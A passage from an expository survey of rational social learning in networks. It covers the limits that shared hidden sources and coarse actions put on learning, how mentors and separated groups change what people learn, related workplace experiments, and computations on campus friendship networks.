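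Let *m* be the smallest number of steps for which *d*ᵐ exceeds *K*. With a million people per generation and 20 neighbours each, *m* is 5, since 20⁴ is 160,000 and 20⁵ is 3.2 million. Paths that go back fewer than *m* steps rarely meet, so up to generation *m* the network looks like a tree and people lose little of what reaches them. By generation *m* + 1, everyone has paths to nearly everyone in generation 1. Dasaratha and He prove that, with a probability approaching 1 as generations get larger, everybody in generation *m* + 1 has at least *K* signals and nobody in generation *m* + 2 has more than *K*, apart from differences that are vanishing fractions of *K*. So generation *m* + 2 learns almost nothing from generation *m* + 1's *K* new signals.

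The upper limit holds because a person's signal count equals both the sum of her weights and the sum of their squares. Everyone in generation 2 gives a weight of 1 to each of her *d* neighbours, so a later person's total weight on generation 1 must be *d* times her total weight on generation 2. When *d* is large, nearly all of her weight is on the *K* signals of generation 1. If that weight adds up to *W*, the sum of the squared weights is at least *W*²/*K*, since it is smallest when the weights are equal. The two sums have to match, so *W* can't be much larger than *K*.

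The theorem covers a single transition between two early generations. It gives no long-run rate of learning, and the evidence for later generations comes from simulations. The "vanishing" result may also require very large generations. With a million people per generation and 20 neighbours each, treating every pair's overlap as equal to the average gives signal counts of roughly 145,000 in generation 5, 800,000 in generation 6 and 1.03 million in generation 7. Generation 7 therefore gains about 230,000 signals, nearly a quarter of what generation 6 brought, so the loss at this size is severe but far from total.

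In a symmetric network, every neighbour is equally informative and every overlap is identical, and this exact balance might have caused the stall. Random links are uneven, so a rational person could in principle exploit the differences, but this doesn't help her much in the transition that Theorem 3 covers.

### What uneven patterns might do

Nobody has settled whether an asymmetric network, with everyone still seeing only the previous generation, could let every position gain more than two signals per generation in the long run. Dasaratha and He leave this question open. Some individuals can, because someone who watches several groups that don't watch each other gains from all of them at once. But the members of those groups learn slowly, so this doesn't show that every position can.

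The proof of Theorem 1 relies on all neighbours being equally well informed, so it can't settle what happens when some know more than others. When neighbours are equally well informed, their disagreements carry no information about the state, and having many of them helps only by reducing the noise in their average. If one neighbour has a count of 50 and another has 40, the difference between their beliefs points towards the truth on average, and a learner might use it to separate some of the newer signals from the older ones. But the people she watches must also have learned from somebody, and not everyone does well in a pattern that keeps some people poorly informed so that others can use the contrast.

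## Other models, and where they disagree

The two-signal bound holds when people announce their exact beliefs, have equally good signals, want to know a fact that never changes, and know exactly who sees whom. Other models drop one or more of these conditions. In some of them people learn slowly even though no source is hidden, and in others a hidden source does little harm.

### Groupthink when everyone sees everyone

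In *Rational Groupthink* (2014, final version 2021), Harel, Mossel and colleagues study a group with no hidden sources. Each of *n* people receives a new private signal in every period and then chooses one of a few actions, as when shopkeepers in separate towns each set a price after a week's trading. Everyone sees all past choices but not other people's signals, and each person wants only to make the best choice in the current period.

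Someone alone in this model keeps receiving signals, so she eventually learns the truth, and her chance of choosing wrongly falls exponentially. If *n* people shared their signals, it would fall *n* times as fast. Harel and colleagues prove that if people see each other's choices but not each other's signals, and the signals are Gaussian, it falls at most four times as fast, however large *n* is.

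The chance of a shared early mistake slows the group's learning. Suppose the state is 1, but everyone's first signals favour 0 and everyone chooses 0. From then on, a person switches to 1 only if her own signals outweigh what she infers from the others' choices. Every period in which nobody switches gives her more evidence for 0, since it means nobody else has had strong enough signals to switch. So she needs stronger and stronger signals to switch.

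With Gaussian signals, we can work out how much she needs. Let *m* be the amount that one signal adds, on average, to the log-odds of the true state. After *t* periods, a person's own signals favour the truth by *mt* on average, with a variance of 2*mt*. Suppose she needs *x* times *mt* to switch. If the state is 1, the probability that someone's signals fall short of this is roughly e^(−(1 − *x*)²*mt*/4). If the state is 0, the probability doesn't shrink towards zero. Each colleague who has not switched is therefore worth about (1 − *x*)²*mt*/4 in favour of state 0. At the switching point, her own evidence balances that of her *n* − 1 colleagues:

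*x* = (*n* − 1)(1 − *x*)²/4, which gives *x* = (√*n* − 1)/(√*n* + 1).

In a group of 100, *x* is 9/11, so someone with 80 percent of the evidence that people typically have by then still goes along with the wrong choice. The mistake lasts if all 100 people are at least 18 percent short of the typical amount. The probability of this falls 4*n*/(√*n* + 1)² times as fast as the error of one person alone, so the group's error can't fall faster than that.

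| People | Greatest speed of learning from choices (one person alone = 1) | Speed if they shared signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.37 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.31 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.76 | 1,000 |

Harel and colleagues also prove that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's private signals almost certainly point strongly to the right choice. They all keep choosing wrongly because nobody can see how close the others are to switching.

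The loss also appears early. Suppose each signal weakens as the group grows, so that one period's signals, pooled, would always be right 84 percent of the time. Harel and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of periods, everyone in a large enough group almost certainly sticks with the first period's majority choice. In a very large group, that majority is right about 79 percent of the time, whereas ten periods of pooled signals would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

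If these people announced their exact beliefs instead, each could work out everyone's signals and no information would be lost. Rich actions like these therefore eliminate groupthink, but not informational confounds. Confounds disappear if everyone can observe everyone else, although groupthink can still occur.

### Repeated choices on any network

Huang and colleagues extend the argument to people who see only their neighbours, as long as some chain of observation leads from anyone to anyone else. They also allow people to plan ahead, for instance by choosing a worse action now to learn more from others' reactions later.

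If the chance of a mistake after *t* periods is roughly e^(−*rt*), then *r* is the speed of learning. Huang and colleagues prove that *r* can't exceed twice the log-odds of the strongest possible signal. For signals that are right 90 percent of the time, this limit is 2 × log 9, or about 4.4. A person learning alone from these signals has a speed of 0.51, so no network can make people learn ten times as fast as they would alone. A network of 1,000 people therefore fails to use at least 99 percent of its information.

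The proof is by contradiction. Everyone in such a network learns at the same speed, since anyone can do about as well as a neighbour by copying her. If this speed were above the ceiling, what people inferred from others' choices would soon outweigh all the evidence from their own signals, and they would ignore those signals. Their choices would then carry no new information, so the evidence from those choices couldn't keep growing so fast.

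No step of this proof involves a hidden source, which supports Dasaratha and He's view that the obstacle is coarse actions. They also point out that Huang and colleagues' ceiling is higher than the one for a group in which everyone sees everyone. When signals are correct 90 percent of the time, Huang and colleagues' ceiling is 8.6 times the speed of one person, while Harel and colleagues' theorem limits such a group to 3.4 times. The shape of the network could therefore still matter a good deal below the ceiling. Nobody has yet measured how much a hidden source adds to the loss when actions are also coarse.

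In the sequential model, where each person acts once, a related theorem limits what any network can do about coarse actions. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, imagine a planner who sees every past choice between two actions and decides what to show each newcomer. A network is one such policy, since it shows each person some of the earlier choices. For a broad class of signals, they prove that if the expected number of mistakes is infinite when everyone sees everything, no disclosure policy makes it finite. Precise information leads a newcomer to ignore her own signal, so her choice tells the planner little. Vague information makes her choice more revealing but also more often wrong. A planner who could dictate how people choose would avoid the problem, so Brandl and colleagues blame incentives, not coarse actions alone. (Their class excludes Gaussian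 signals.)

### When a link between other people does harm

When people observe each other's exact beliefs, someone who sees all her predecessors can subtract all duplicated information, so the links among them don't affect what she learns. Noguchi and colleagues show that when people observe only which of two actions others chose, those links can help or hurt learning.

In the simplest example, three people choose in turn between 0 and 1, and each has a signal that is right 90 percent of the time. Person 3 sees both of the others' choices. If person 2 doesn't see person 1's choice, the network is a star, and persons 1 and 2 each follow their own signal. Person 3 then effectively has three signals and is right 97.2 percent of the time.

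In the complete network, person 2 also sees person 1. If person 1 chooses 0, person 2 chooses 0 whatever her signal is, because a contrary signal only makes her undecided, and undecided people choose 0 in this example. This happens half the time, and when it does, person 3 learns nothing from person 2. Person 3's accuracy falls to 93.6 percent. When people see fewer choices, their own choices depend more on their signals. Noguchi and colleagues call this the responsiveness effect.

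Their other example has three possible signals.

| Signal | Probability if the state is 1 | Probability if the state is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad news | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary good news | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conclusive good news | 0.1 | 0 |

Person 3 is now right slightly more often in the complete network (77.05 percent of the time) than in the star (76.6 percent). If person 2 sees person 1 choose 0 but still chooses 1, person 2 must have had conclusive good news, so person 3 can be certain. In the star, person 2's choice of 1 could also come from ordinary good news. Noguchi and colleagues call this the overturning effect.

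Their main theorem generalises both examples. A network can be strictly best for the last person, for some combination of prior beliefs and signals, if and only if she sees everyone. Any pattern of links among the others can therefore be best. The "only if" part is easy, because she can always ignore someone she sees.

The theorem rules out any ranking of networks that holds for all signals, but it doesn't show how much networks differ under ordinary conditions. The proof gives each person her own prior and set of signals, chosen to suit the target network. In the four-person example, which makes the shield the best network, the last person's own signal usually reveals the state outright, so the other people's links affect her choice only when she receives one of two rarer signals.

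### Guinea pigs

Because of the responsiveness effect, it may help to make some people choose before they can see anyone else. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied this strategy and called such people guinea pigs. They lose the chance to learn from others, but their choices give later people independent evidence. Sgroi considered the strategy for a planner and for a firm whose product may be good or bad, and suggested that firms use promotions to overcome herding.

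Noguchi and colleagues calculate the best number of guinea pigs when everyone after them sees all earlier choices. In their model, a signal reveals the state with probability ε and is otherwise right with probability *p*. For any odd number of people, if *p* is 0.6 and ε is below about 2.4 percent, the last person does best when everyone else is a guinea pig. If ε is above 13 percent, she does best in the complete network. Between these values, an intermediate number of guinea pigs can be best. If *p* is 0.9, the two thresholds are 62 and 78 percent. So guinea pigs are most useful when ordinary signals are good and conclusive ones are rare.

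### A hidden source that does no harm

*Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* (Guo, Xiong and Gao, 2026) describes a network in which people sometimes learn the truth despite a hidden common source, Vera. She sees four people who acted alone, so her choice follows the majority of five signals, theirs and her own. Many followers each see Vera and one other person who acted alone. An observer sees all the followers but not Vera, and everyone else comes after the observer in single file.

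If signals are right 80 percent of the time, Vera is right 94.2 percent of the time. Even when a follower's own signal and her other neighbour both contradict Vera, their combined evidence is right only 94.1 percent of the time, so she copies Vera. The observer therefore sees only copies and can't do better than Vera.

If signals are right only 70 percent of the time, Vera is right 83.7 percent of the time and two agreeing signals are right 84.5 percent of the time, so followers whose two signals both contradict her overrule her. If Vera chose 1, 91 percent of followers choose 1 when she is right and 51 percent do when she is wrong. If she chose 0, 9 percent choose 1 when she is right and 49 percent do when she is wrong. With enough followers, the observer can tell these four cases apart and learn the state. Society therefore learns the truth when signals are less than about 79 percent accurate,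 but not when they are more accurate.

With Gaussian signals and exact beliefs, the same observer would never have more than 10.8 signals' worth of information, however many followers she saw. This is because, in any large crowd with one unseen source, Gaussian signals make a change of state look just like a change in Vera's evidence. When signals take only two values, the state changes the proportions of followers whose signals are for and against, and Vera's evidence doesn't affect those proportions.

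The limits on what an observer can learn from a large crowd therefore depend on the Gaussian assumption more than the four-person examples do. Dasaratha and He's simulation with many weak signals had only two people at each stage, so it doesn't test this. But a rough calculation suggests that the assumption is safe if each person's evidence comes from many observations. If everyone has 100 observations that are each right 55 percent of the time, an observer would need on the order of ten thousand neighbours before she could learn much from the shape of the distribution of their opinions.

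### A state that keeps changing

*Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023) lets the state drift over time, so old information gradually loses its value. Its main example has one perfectly informed source, many media outlets and a member of the public who sees only the outlets. Krishna Dasaratha is also an author of the fixed-state theorems.

Suppose the state is the typical wage in some trade, which changes each month by a random amount with variance 1. Every outlet knows last month's wage exactly from the source and does some noisy research on this month's. If the research has an error variance of 1, an outlet's best estimate is halfway between its research and last month's wage. When the wage rises from 20 to 21, the outlets' estimates average about 20.5. A reader can't learn the new wage from this average, however many outlets she reads, because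 20.5 fits a rise from 20 to 21 exactly as well as a fall from 21 to 20. Last month's wage is an informational confound, and it leaves her estimate with an error variance of at least 0.25.

Now suppose that half the outlets do worse research, with an error variance of 3. They give it a weight of only 1/4, so their estimates average about 20.25 while the better outlets' still average 20.5. A reader who knows which outlets are which can compute

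3 × 20.5 − 2 × 20.25 = 21.

The weights of 3 and −2 cancel last month's wage and leave this month's. With 100 outlets, this estimate has an error variance of 0.06. She is better off because half the outlets are worse informed.

Dasaratha and colleagues prove a general version for large random networks. If everyone has many neighbours of each of at least two signal qualities, there is an equilibrium in which everyone's error about the previous period's state shrinks as fast as possible. This holds for a wide range of linking patterns. If all signals are equally good and each person's neighbours all see the same people, the error never falls below some fixed level, however large the network. The resulting welfare loss has no upper limit when the state changes slowly and signals are weak.

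They also found that differences in people's network positions are a poor substitute for differences in signal quality. If almost everyone tracked the state well, people with equally good signals would weight old and new information in nearly the same way. Separating old information from new would then take large positive and negative weights, which would also magnify the noise in each neighbour's signal. In their calculations on social networks from Indian villages, varying signal quality helped much more than choosing a favourable network.

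### Unequal signals when the state is fixed

Dasaratha and He respond that the changing-state paper has no formal results on how learning differs across networks, whereas with a fixed state the network can determine whether almost all private information is lost or none is. But their theorems assume that everyone's signals are equally good, and unequal signals also improve learning when the state is fixed.

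In one example, each generation has 100 people, who all see the whole previous generation. Half have signals worth 1 + δ ordinary signals each and half have signals worth 1 − δ, so the total is still 100. Everyone in a generation has learned the same thing from earlier ones, so subtracting the average log-odds of the worse-informed half from that of the better-informed half removes this hidden part completely. The difference is worth 100δ² signals. The next table gives the long-run gain per generation when people use the best weights.

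| δ | Worth of the two kinds of signal | Signals gained per generation, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 2.97 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 and 0.75 | 8.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 26.5 |

The two-signal bound therefore holds only for equal signals. With any fixed inequality, the gain grows in proportion to the size of the generation. Dasaratha and colleagues found an extreme version of this in their model, where making one person's signal much worse can benefit everyone. Someone with almost no evidence of her own repeats what her generation learned from the last one, so everyone who sees her can subtract that shared information. The same would happen with a fixed state.

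The two papers also set different standards. In the changing-state paper, people learn well if their errors shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, whether they use all of their neighbours' signals or a quarter of them. Aggregative efficiency measures the fraction they use. In the last row of the table, people do well by the changing-state standard but waste nearly three quarters of all signals, and they would waste none in single file. So the quality of people's signals can determine whether a larger crowd helps at all, and the network can still determine how much of the crowd's information gets used.

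Using the contrast also requires knowing other people's beliefs precisely. In the last row, a person's weights on the better-informed half add up to about 25 and her weights on the worse-informed half to about −24. If she overestimated the better-informed half's average log-odds by 0.1, her own log-odds would be too high by 2.5, enough to turn an even chance into 92 percent. She must also know whose signals are better.

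### Knowing who sees whom

Everyone in Dasaratha and He's model knows the entire network, even in their theorem on random links, where people know which links formed. They say it is an open question whether similar results hold when people know only the link probabilities. Not knowing the network can't help a single person if everyone else behaves as before. But it also changes the weights others put on what they observe, and since rational weights are not the ones that let later people learn the most, the overall effect isn't obvious.

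People may not need to know the whole network. Dasaratha and colleagues note that in their changing-state model, a person needs only the variances and covariances of her neighbours' errors, which she could estimate from past records much as in a regression. This works because each person's weights stay the same from period to period. When the state is fixed, the best weights change from one generation to the next, and the state is drawn only once, so people have no comparable past cases to learn from.

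Guo and colleagues study people who arrive in random order, but everyone knows both the network and the order before anyone acts. They find that networks that learn under most orders can withstand a limited number of hostile changes to their links. A complete network fails in their model, but it succeeds once it includes enough guinea pigs, whose number can grow far more slowly than the population. These results apply to changes that everyone knows about and don't cover cases where people don't know the network.

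*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) models a learner who is slightly unsure how often people distort or misunderstand messages as they pass them on. She reasons perfectly and knows exactly how far she is from the original sources. As that distance grows, what she learns about the state approaches nothing, even if she has infinitely many sources.

Suppose that after many retellings 51 percent of messages say that avocados are healthy. A learner who knew that people distort messages equally often in both directions could conclude from enough messages that the claim is true. But if people might be slightly more inclined to exaggerate the benefits than to deny them, a false claim could produce the same 51 percent. More messages would only help the learner measure that percentage more accurately. In Dasaratha and He's model, people pass on beliefs without error, so no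 information is lost in the single file, even though evidence there travels through the most people. If people weren't sure how accurately others pass on what they hear, the single file could be among the worst arrangements.

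## Changing who sees what

A large firm or hospital couldn't have its people learn one after another in a single line, even if messages always arrived intact. People usually join in cohorts and learn from those who came just before them. In these generations networks, each cohort adds very little to what people know. Dasaratha and He consider two changes an organisation could make, giving every newcomer a mentor or dividing its workers into groups that never see each other. In their model, mentors help everyone who comes later, while separation helps only the people who can see all the groups and leaves the workers worse off.

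### One mentor each

Suppose each person sees the whole previous generation of *K* people and also learns the private signal of one of them, her mentor. Dasaratha and He prove in Corollary 2 that person *i* then has more than *i* − *K* signals, so aggregative efficiency is 1.

The proof takes three lines. Every senior learned the same things from earlier generations, so each senior's log-odds *l* are a shared part *S* plus her own signal *x*. Using *m* for the mentor and *j* for any other senior:

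*S* = *l*ₘ − *x*ₘ
*x*ⱼ = *l*ⱼ − *S*
newcomer's log-odds = her own signal + *S* + the sum of all the seniors' signals

The newcomer's total includes every earlier signal once. The other newcomers' totals differ only by their own signals, so the next generation can repeat the calculation.

For example, a newcomer sees ten seniors whose log-odds add up to 31. Her mentor is at 3.0 and says her own evidence was worth 0.4, so the shared part is 2.6. A senior at 1.9 seems fairly confident but must have found evidence of −0.7, which points the other way. The ten seniors' own signals add up to 31 − 26 = 5.0, and adding the shared part once gives the newcomer 7.6 before she uses her own signal. Without the mentor, she would have done little more than average the ten beliefs, reaching about 3.3.

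The next table applies this to generations of ten. The fourth column shows what happens if only generation 3 has mentors.

| Generation | Signals available | Count without mentors | Count if only generation 3 has mentors | Count if every generation has mentors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 21 | 12.98 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 31 | 14.95 | 22.94 | 31 |
| 5 | 41 | 16.90 | 24.88 | 41 |
| 10 | 91 | 26.61 | 34.52 | 91 |

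Mentoring a single generation gives everyone after it the equivalent of about eight more signals, but learning immediately returns to its slow rate. Mentors also cannot recover the information that earlier generations have already lost. If mentoring began with generation 11, its members would have the equivalent of 36.6 signals out of 101, and later generations would remain 64 signals short of the total, although aggregative efficiency would still be 1.

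The mentor's one signal helps far more than an extra generation of visible predecessors, which raised the long-run gain from 1.9 signals to only 2.75. It shows a newcomer the entire shared part, whereas older people's beliefs show her only some of what went into it. Dasaratha and He point out that the mentor could equally well pass on her best estimate from before she saw her own signal.

The corollary requires all the seniors to have learned from the same people. If they learned from different people, one mentor's signal shows what that mentor inherited but not what the others inherited.

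### How accurate the mentor has to be

The proof uses only addition and subtraction, so it works for signals of any distribution and for seniors whose evidence differs in quality. The result is much more sensitive to errors in what the mentor says. With ten seniors, the newcomer's rule puts a weight of 1 on the log-odds of each of the nine other seniors, −8 on her mentor's log-odds and +9 on her mentor's signal. If the mentor overstates her signal by 0.3, the newcomer's log-odds are too high by 2.7, which is enough to turn an even chance into 94 percent.

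A newcomer who knows that reports are imprecise will rely on them less, so she stays calibrated but learns less. Suppose one mentor speaks to all the newcomers in a generation, and her report of her signal contains a random error whose variance is *v* times that of a signal. With the best weights, the long-run gain per generation is

(*K* + (2*K* − 1)*v*) / (1 + *Kv*).

| Variance of the error, as a share of a signal's variance | Gain with 10 people per generation | Gain with 100 people per generation |
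| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 9.3 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| No mentor | 1.9 | 1.99 |

Larger generations need more accurate mentors. By comparing her mentor's belief with the seniors' average belief, a newcomer can tell how far the mentor's signal was from the seniors' average signal, so she can work out that average from the mentor's report of the signal. The average of a hundred signals has a hundredth of the variance of one, and a reporting error with the same variance as the average halves what she gains. Several mentors with independent errors would help, since ten mentors whose errors each have a variance of 0.1 are as good as one with 0.01.

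The newcomer must also know whom her mentor learned from. If the mentor alone had heard a rumour worth 0.5 in log-odds, a newcomer who didn't know this would assume it was part of what all ten seniors inherited. She would subtract it nine times although it had been counted only once, so evidence of 0.5 in favour would count as 4 against.

Mentors lose nothing by telling the truth in this model, because they have already acted. Where colleagues compete for pay, a mentor might prefer to keep what she knows to herself. Mentoring could also weaken newcomers' incentive to gather evidence. Dasaratha and He observe that if people must spend money or effort to get their own evidence, they may rely on others when they can see everything. Their point concerns a network in which everyone sees everyone, but it applies equally to mentoring. A mentored newcomer in generation 10 inherits 90 signals. If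 σ is 3, those alone make her right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and her own signal improves this by about 0.005 percentage points. She has almost no reason to work for that signal, and if nobody does, the organisation gains no new information.

A mentor's signal can reveal the other seniors' signals only because the newcomer sees their exact beliefs. If she saw only that ten seniors had all bought a product, learning why one of them bought it would tell her little about the other nine. When actions are this coarse, people may need to see many signals. Brandl and colleagues note that learning would be efficient for any informative signals if everyone could see them all. Consistent with this, larger groups in the laboratory experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) learned faster than smaller ones when participants saw each other's signals as well as actions, but not when they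 saw only actions.

### Keeping groups apart

Dasaratha and He's other proposal does not change how much newcomers know, but it changes what a decision-maker can learn from them. Each generation now has *K* workers and one executive. The workers belong to permanent groups, which Dasaratha and He call information silos, and each worker sees only the previous members of her own group. The executive sees all the workers of the previous generation, and nobody sees the executive.

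Each group is a small generations network of its own, so by Theorem 1 its members gain 2 − 1/size signals per generation in the long run. No two groups have a common source, so the executive can add up what she learns from them. Her long-run gain per generation is the sum of 2 − 1/size over all the groups (Corollary 3).

The table below shows some of the possibilities with six workers. The last two columns add the workers' gains to the executive's, counting hers once or three times.

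| Group sizes | Gain for each worker | Gain for all six workers together | Gain for the executive | Total, executive's weight 1 | Total, executive's weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.83 | 11 | 1.83 | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| 3, 3 | 1.67 | 10 | 3.33 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.67, 1.5 or 1 | 9 | 4.17 | 13.2 | 21.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

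Proposition 7 gives the best way to divide any number of workers when the executive's learning counts at least as much as one worker's. If it counts between one and two times as much, the organisation should divide its workers into pairs, with one group of one or three if the number of workers is odd. If it counts more than twice as much, each worker should work alone and learn only from the previous holder of the same position.

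This follows from two features of the formulas. A group of *s* workers gains *s*(2 − 1/*s*) = 2*s* − 1 signals per generation, so splitting any group in two reduces the workers' total gain by one signal per generation, whatever the sizes. And for a given number of groups, the executive learns most when their sizes are as equal as possible. Splitting a pair raises her gain from 1.5 to 2, which makes up for the workers' loss only if her gain has a weight of at least 2. Splitting a group of four into pairs raises her gain by 1.25, which is worthwhile even at a weight of 1.

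The result doesn't cover weights below 1. According to the formulas, the best structure for six workers is a single open group if the executive's weight is below 2/3, two groups of three if it is between 2/3 and 6/7, and pairs if it is between 6/7 and 2.

### What the workers lose

Workers in small groups never get the large head start that an open group gets in its second generation. The long-run rates leave this out, so they understate what workers lose by being separated. At those rates, even workers who work alone gain one signal per generation, compared with fewer than two in an open group. The table below gives signal counts in generation 10 for an organisation with 100 workers per generation.

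| Arrangement | Worker's count | Executive's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One open group | 117 | 117 |
| Pairs | 15.3 | 718 |
| Everyone alone | 10 | 901 |

Workers in pairs learn at three quarters of the open group's long-run rate, but by generation 10 they have about an eighth as much information. Proposition 7 leaves out this loss because its objective includes only long-run rates.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how strong the signals are. If σ is 3, everybody in the open group is right 99.98 percent of the time by generation 10. Pairing the workers reduces their accuracy to 90 percent and barely improves the executive's. If σ is 20, pairing reduces the workers' accuracy from 71 to 58 percent and raises the executive's from 71 to 91 percent. Separation therefore suits an organisation with weak evidence in which one person makes the important decisions.

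Workers would never choose it, since each always does better by seeing more people. Noguchi and colleagues describe a similar gap between the private and social value of a link in their model of coarse actions. Sgroi's guinea pigs make the same sacrifice for later people.

The executive must also keep her own views from the workers. If every group saw her decisions, they would become a common source, and a later executive could subtract their influence only if she could see those decisions too. This condition seems unrealistic, because workers in a real firm would very likely find out what the executive decided.

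The model also omits most of the usual reasons for disliking silos. Its workers make separate decisions, so they never need to coordinate or pass work to each other, and no two groups waste effort on the same problem. Dasaratha and He list ordinary causes of silos, such as pay schemes that discourage teams from cooperating, incompatible databases and technical jargon. They cite *The Silo Effect* (2015), in which Gillian Tett documents silos in government, technology firms and banks, some of them decades old, and argues that silos harm organisations by blocking the exchange of information. Dasaratha and He's own result is about one benefit of silos, to be weighed against such harms. It also depends on people's signals being equally good. If some were better than others, an executive could learn a great deal even from a single open group.

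Accurate mentors would remove the benefit of separating the workers. If the workers formed one open group and everyone, including the executive, had a mentor, everyone would gain *K* signals per generation. Dividing the workers would then only reduce what they know. So the case for separation is strongest where people can't or won't explain what they found out for themselves.

### Evidence from workplaces

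Dasaratha and He cite two field experiments in support of mentoring, and call one of them "potentially consistent" with their explanation. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) studied 653 sales agents in a call centre that sells television, phone and internet services. They paired agents at random for four weeks. Some pairs received worksheets prompting them to meet and ask each other for advice, some received rewards for raising their joint revenue, some received both, and a control group received neither.

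The meetings raised revenue per call by 24 percent during the four weeks. Twenty weeks later, sales in the two groups with meetings were still 18 to 21 percent above those of the control groups. Rewards alone raised revenue by 13 percent, but this gain disappeared when the rewards ended. The article published later that year gives a more cautious figure for the meetings, an average gain of more than 15 percent that lasted at least 20 weeks.

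These results bear on the assumption that mentors share what they know. Agents' pay depended partly on how they ranked against colleagues, yet they gave useful advice once they had a reason to talk. Adding rewards to the meetings made little difference. Sandvik and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was how hard agents found it to ask for help. One agent mentioned an "intimidation factor" that had kept her from approaching coworkers.

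The results do not show that the meetings removed an informational confound. Most of the worksheets recorded practical knowledge, such as how to pitch a bundle of products or deal with a failed credit check. Agents also gained most when their partner was a high performer, which suggests that they were learning skills from each other. In Dasaratha and He's model, it makes no difference which senior acts as mentor, because they all inherited the same shared part and any of them can reveal it.

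*Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* describes a field experiment with actual mentors, also at a company that sells such services by phone. When the company assigned mentors to new agents without asking them, those agents earned 19 percent more daily revenue over their first two months than colleagues without mentors. The programme cost $97,000 and brought in $536,000 of extra revenue over six months. When new agents could choose whether to have a mentor, mentors made no difference to those who opted in, and those who opted out were much less productive. So people who need a mentor may not ask for one. Here too, mentors probably helped by passing on knowledge about the job, and the experiment did not vary how many other colleagues the new agents could watch. Corollary 2 implies that this number matters a lot, because a mentor's signal is worth only one signal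 to somebody who sees nobody else.

In the other study that Dasaratha and He cite, *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants, and productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Dasaratha and He point to one part of the programme, which had plants document the reasons for machine failures and defects. Such records could serve the same purpose as a mentor, since they preserve what somebody found out as well as what they did about it.

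But the consultants changed many practices together, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the records. IPA (2017), a research organisation that summarised the study, lists simple measurements that some firms had never made, including defect counts and machine idle time. Lacking such figures is a different problem from seeing several opinions and being unable to tell what they share. Neither Bloom and colleagues nor Sandvik and colleagues set out to test for confounding. Field experiments in which people name their sources come closer to doing so.

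## Calculations on real and random networks

Calculations can isolate the effect of confounding, which the workplace experiments could not. Dasaratha and He use real students' friendship links to compute exactly how much information the students would gather if they all reasoned perfectly and learned only through those links.

### Computing everyone's signal count

The algorithm keeps a list of signal counts and a table of the covariances between people's log-odds, measured in signals. Person 1 has a count of 1 and a variance of 1. The algorithm then takes everyone else in order and does three things for each person.

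1. It looks up her neighbours' variances and covariances in the table and solves the simultaneous equations for her weights on them.
2. It multiplies each weight by that neighbour's signal count, adds up the products, and adds 1 for her own signal. The result is her signal count and also her variance.
3. It fills in her row of the table. Her covariance with any earlier person is the weighted sum of her neighbours' covariances with that person. Her own signal adds nothing here, because it is independent of everything that came before.

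For the diamond, these steps produce the following table. The last entry in each row is that person's signal count.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 1 | | | |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Person 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Person 4 | 4/3 | 2 | 2 | 11/3 |

Person 2 sees only person 1, so her weight is 1, her count is 1 + 1 = 2 and her covariance with person 1 is 1. Person 3 has the same weight and count. Her covariance with person 2 is her weight of 1 times the covariance between persons 1 and 2, which gives 1. The equations solved earlier give person 4 weights of 2/3, so her count is 1 + (2/3)(2) + (2/3)(2) = 11/3 and her covariance with person 1 is (2/3)(1) + (2/3)(1) = 4/3. A reader working by hand can check each row, because a person's covariance with a neighbour always equals that neighbour's signal count.

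The table makes it easy to add people. Suppose person 5 sees person 4 and also person 1, the critic. Her equations are

*b*₁ + (4/3)*b*₄ = 1
(4/3)*b*₁ + (11/3)*b*₄ = 11/3

and the solution is −11/17 for the critic and 21/17 for person 4. Her count is 83/17, or about 4.88 out of 5. Without the critic, she would have 4.67. Seeing the source one step late therefore recovers about two thirds of the loss. It can't recover the rest, because person 4 has already given the friends' signals less weight than her own.

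For *n* people with at most *d* neighbours each, the number of arithmetic steps grows like *nd*³ + *n*²*d*. The first term comes from solving the equations and the second from filling in the table. With 7,714 people who each see 35 others, the two terms are about 330 million and 2.1 billion, and a computer can do that many steps in seconds.

This speed depends on Gaussian signals and rich actions. In *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network*, Lu, Chong and colleagues (2024) studied people who see only which of two options others chose. They found that full Bayesian reasoning took too much computation to simulate even for networks of about a thousand people, so they simulated people who follow the majority among the choices they see and their own signal.

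### Friendships on 100 campuses

The friendship data come from Facebook, which supplied them for *Social Structure of Facebook Networks* (Traud, Mucha and Porter, 2011). They cover every user and friendship within each of 100 American colleges and universities on one day in September 2005. Both people had to confirm a friendship, so all links are mutual.

Dasaratha and He keep only undergraduates due to graduate between 2006 and 2009. The networks vary in size from 471 students at Caltech to 26,748 at Penn State, with an average of 7,714. The average number of friends per student ranges from 32 at Michigan Technological University to 113 at Harvard.

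Friendships don't determine who learns from whom, so the researchers drew 1,000 random orders of acting for each campus. Of any two friends, the one who acts later sees the other's belief. A student with 70 friends therefore sees the beliefs of about 35 of them on average.

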